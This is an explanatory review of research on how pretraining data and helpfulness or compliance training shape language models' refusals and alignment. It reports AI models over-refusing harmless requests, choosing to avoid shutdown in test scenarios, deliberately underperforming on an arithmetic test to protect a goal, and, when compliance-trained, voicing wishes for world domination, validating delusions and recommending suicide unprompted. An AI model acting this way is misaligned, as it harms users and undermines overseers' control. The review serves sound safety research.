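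Some developers also shape pretraining data on purpose. Commenters on the 2024 post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of the data for Gemma 2, one of the three base models tested, and that Alibaba had included instructions and answers in the pretraining data for its Qwen2 models. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which researchers rewrote harmful web pages as dialogues where an assistant declines a request and explains why.

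*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested base models whose pretraining text included regular reflections on safety. Attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time against an ordinary base model, 2.9% against one trained with the reflections, and 1.0% against a variant. The paper also shows that pretraining can cause over-refusal. SafeLM, an earlier model with safety built into its pretraining, refused to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because this was "not appropriate".

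Chatbot text in the pretraining data can't explain every refusal. The 2024 post included Meta's LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, and it refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some were claims that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. One commenter suggested that people on the internet often write that they can't help because they don't know how.

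Anthropic's 2022 models could have learned the same habit of replying "I don't understand" from the same kind of text. If so, helpfulness training should remove some of their early harmlessness. The reply is unhelpful when the question is clear, whatever the subject, so workers who want help will rate it poorly. A model that stops giving it will provide more harmful help, even if training has taught it nothing about harm.

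The Pythia figures fit this account only loosely. Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests with no further training, while the smaller Pythia 2.8B refused 1.4% of unsafe prompts after Chehbouni and colleagues trained it on helpfulness data. The tests used different prompts as well as different models, so the gap may have other causes.

### Dispositions other than refusal

Pretraining text also affects what a model chooses without a harmful request. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it, and counted how often each model picked the misaligned one.

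The base model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well, which made up about 1% of the text, lowered it to 9%. These documents covered scenarios like those in the test, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents.

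Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining picked the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one with the added documents picked it 9% of the time. Differences in pretraining data can therefore still affect behavior considerably after identical assistant training. The assistant training included about 150,000 safety examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether the difference would remain after training for helpfulness alone.

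### When harmless data does weaken caution

Training on harmless data can make a model less safe, although the fellows' control experiment might suggest otherwise. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* describes training Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on harmless data in nine languages. In some combinations of training language and test language, the models became four times as likely to comply with unsafe prompts. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared several training methods on the same harmless data and found that the choice of method had little effect on safety in small training runs but a large effect on resistance to attacks in bigger runs.

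Helpfulness data may also affect a model's values differently from other harmless data. In another experiment, researchers used synthetic documents to teach Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion for animals, then trained it further on either general helpfulness data or coding data. On a test of compassion, the models trained by imitation scored 35.7% after helpfulness data and 65.2% after coding data. With reinforcement learning, the scores were 18.7% and 32.0%. These scores compare the two kinds of data with each other, so they don't establish how far the helpfulness data lowered the original score.

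A model that starts with a good disposition may therefore not keep it through further training. How much it keeps seems to depend on the data, the language, the training method and the length of training.

### A new meaning of "helpful-only"

Developers now mostly use "helpful-only" for models they have trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. They need such models for research. For example, they learn little from testing whether a model could help an attacker build a weapon if the model refuses to answer.

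The 2022 experiments only left out the harmlessness comparisons. Training for full compliance is a different intervention because it makes refusal an error.

The meaning changed partly because the starting models changed. When a base model hardly ever refuses, developers can get a compliant assistant just by leaving out the harmlessness data. A base model that refuses half of all harmful requests needs further training before it will comply. Many developers also start from a finished assistant that already has safety training.

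### What compliance-trained models do

The fellows tested five helpful-only models in the new sense. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two, one of them called Jinx, came from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Some helpful-only models were misaligned in ways that went well beyond complying with harmful requests. In response to open-ended questions, Jinx often recommended dangerous or criminal acts and expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave such answers far less often, and the wishes it expressed were mostly for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

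Other models kept some behaviour from their earlier training. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests. When a user questioned a harmful answer, Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx often expressed regret and called the answer inappropriate. The fellows thought this suggested that the models had learned to comply without acquiring a character that fitted this behaviour.

All the models except Sonnet 4.5 validated users' delusions. Training a model not to refuse may also teach it not to contradict people, which would resemble the rise in agreement with stereotypes that Li and colleagues found. Most of the five also kept helping with harmful requests when their instructions told them to refuse, which is odd because they are meant to follow instructions and did follow others.

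The influence of the starting model is especially clear on political topics that the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive. The ordinary Qwen3.5 model gave the party's view in 72.5% of its replies and refused in another 21%. The helpful-only version no longer refused, but it gave the party's view in 96.5% of its replies. For the helpful-only Opus 4.5, the rate was zero.

To find out whether the training itself caused these faults, the fellows trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply. The new models became somewhat misaligned, and the misalignment mostly increased as training continued. They also showed regret and agreed too readily with users. Control models trained on the same amount of harmless data did not become badly misaligned, so the cause was probably the content of the compliance training rather than the extra training itself. Compliance training often caused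 more misalignment in base models than in finished assistants.

Most of these faults were avoidable. The fellows wrote a description of a coherent helpful-only character and also trained models on it, using questions and answers about the character and synthetic documents. These models were less misaligned, expressed less regret and were more likely to refuse harmful requests when instructed to, but they still often validated delusions. Those trained on the synthetic documents also did badly on purpose more often in an arithmetic test when a good score threatened their assigned goal.

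### OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o

OpenAI reported a more disturbing case in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which studied a version of GPT-4o never trained to refuse. OpenAI had rewarded this model for answering every query, including requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions. On 44 questions meant to bring out bad behaviour, 7% of its replies showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

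In about half of those replies, the user had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life and the model recommended suicide. Most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The OpenAI researchers thought the compliance training had spread to questions it was never meant to affect. The questions were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so 7% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in everyday use.

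Nobody had asked the model for any of this harmful content. InstructGPT's training had seemed to leave such unrequested harm unchanged or to reduce it. The GPT-4o case suggests that unrequested harm can rise too when training includes enough harmful requests. A model trained to give self-harm instructions to people who request them may start giving them to people who don't.

After further training on some harmless, ordinary human-written data, the helpful-only GPT-4o produced up to three times as many misaligned replies, mostly of the same types as before. Training on other good data lowered the rate or left it about the same.

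The OpenAI researchers also rewarded safety-trained and helpful-only versions of another model, o3-mini, for wrong advice. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned. When they trained the two versions of GPT-4o to imitate wrong advice, the starting model made little difference. They suggested that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own replies, than in imitation. Anthropic's 2022 policies learned by reinforcement learning, which is another reason to expect that their starting point mattered.

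### How far this bears on the 2022 comparison

For the most part, a model trained to comply with everything can't confirm or refute a result about models trained on helpfulness comparisons. Jinx's stated wish for world domination isn't evidence of how training on a preference for good cover letters affects a model, and the residual refusals in Sonnet 4.5 don't show that helpfulness training preserves caution.

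The reply doesn't apply to the mathematics dialogues or the harmless controls, since neither rewarded compliance with harmful requests. Both are evidence against a general claim that any training in following instructions makes a model help with harm. They are consistent with the rise in harmfulness that Bai and colleagues measured in December 2022, when training did include harmful requests.

The December policy falls somewhere between the two meanings of "helpful-only". It was trained on red-team prompts with a reward for helpfulness alone, though it was never told to answer everything. The later work on compliance training is therefore more relevant to it than to the April policies, and suggests also checking such a policy for harmful content that users didn't ask for.

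### Recent training on helpfulness alone

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the 2022 design by training a current base model with reinforcement learning on helpfulness comparisons alone and measuring its harmfulness before and after. The closest studies differ in important ways.

*Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether later training erodes safe behaviour in models that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. All the starting models scored poorly on safety because they tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information, so they had little safe behaviour to lose. The researchers therefore trained three models for safety first and then for helpfulness, and the safety training persisted. This result applies to starting models that have had deliberate safety training, which Anthropic's 2022 starting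 models lacked.

Liu (2025) came closer to the original question in *PEO*, which tests a method for combining objectives. As a baseline, Liu used Direct Preference Optimization to train four models on pairs of answers chosen for helpfulness alone. Each model had first learned from a public dataset to follow instructions. Two other models then scored the four models' answers to prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset for helpfulness (higher is better) and harm (lower is better). The table gives the average scores.

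| Starting model | Helpfulness: before / after helpfulness training | Harm: before / after helpfulness training | Harm after harmlessness training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.44 / 6.31 | −7.60 / −7.86 | −12.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.01 / 5.74 | −7.52 / −7.57 | −10.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.92 / 7.58 | −6.72 / −6.75 | −9.83 |
| Gemma 2B | 8.55 / 8.16 | −6.83 / −6.44 | −7.18 |

Helpfulness training left the harm scores almost unchanged. It didn't raise the helpfulness scores of the Mistral and Gemma models either, so only the two Llama models show how becoming more helpful affects harm. Both scored much higher on helpfulness without becoming noticeably more or less harmful, while training for harmlessness lowered their harm scores by 3 to 5 points.

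On four other sets of prompts, which consist mainly of ordinary requests, the harm scores of all four models fell after helpfulness training, usually by about a point or less. This is roughly what one would expect if helpfulness training reduces the harmful content that models produce without being asked but doesn't discourage them from helping with harmful requests.

Liu's results don't show whether the December 2022 rise would recur. An average over many prompts can stay the same while some replies become more harmful and others less so. The answers also came from a different dataset, where the more helpful answer in a pair may often have been the safer one. The models had also already learned to follow instructions, which may have made them more willing to assist with harm before Liu took the first measurement.
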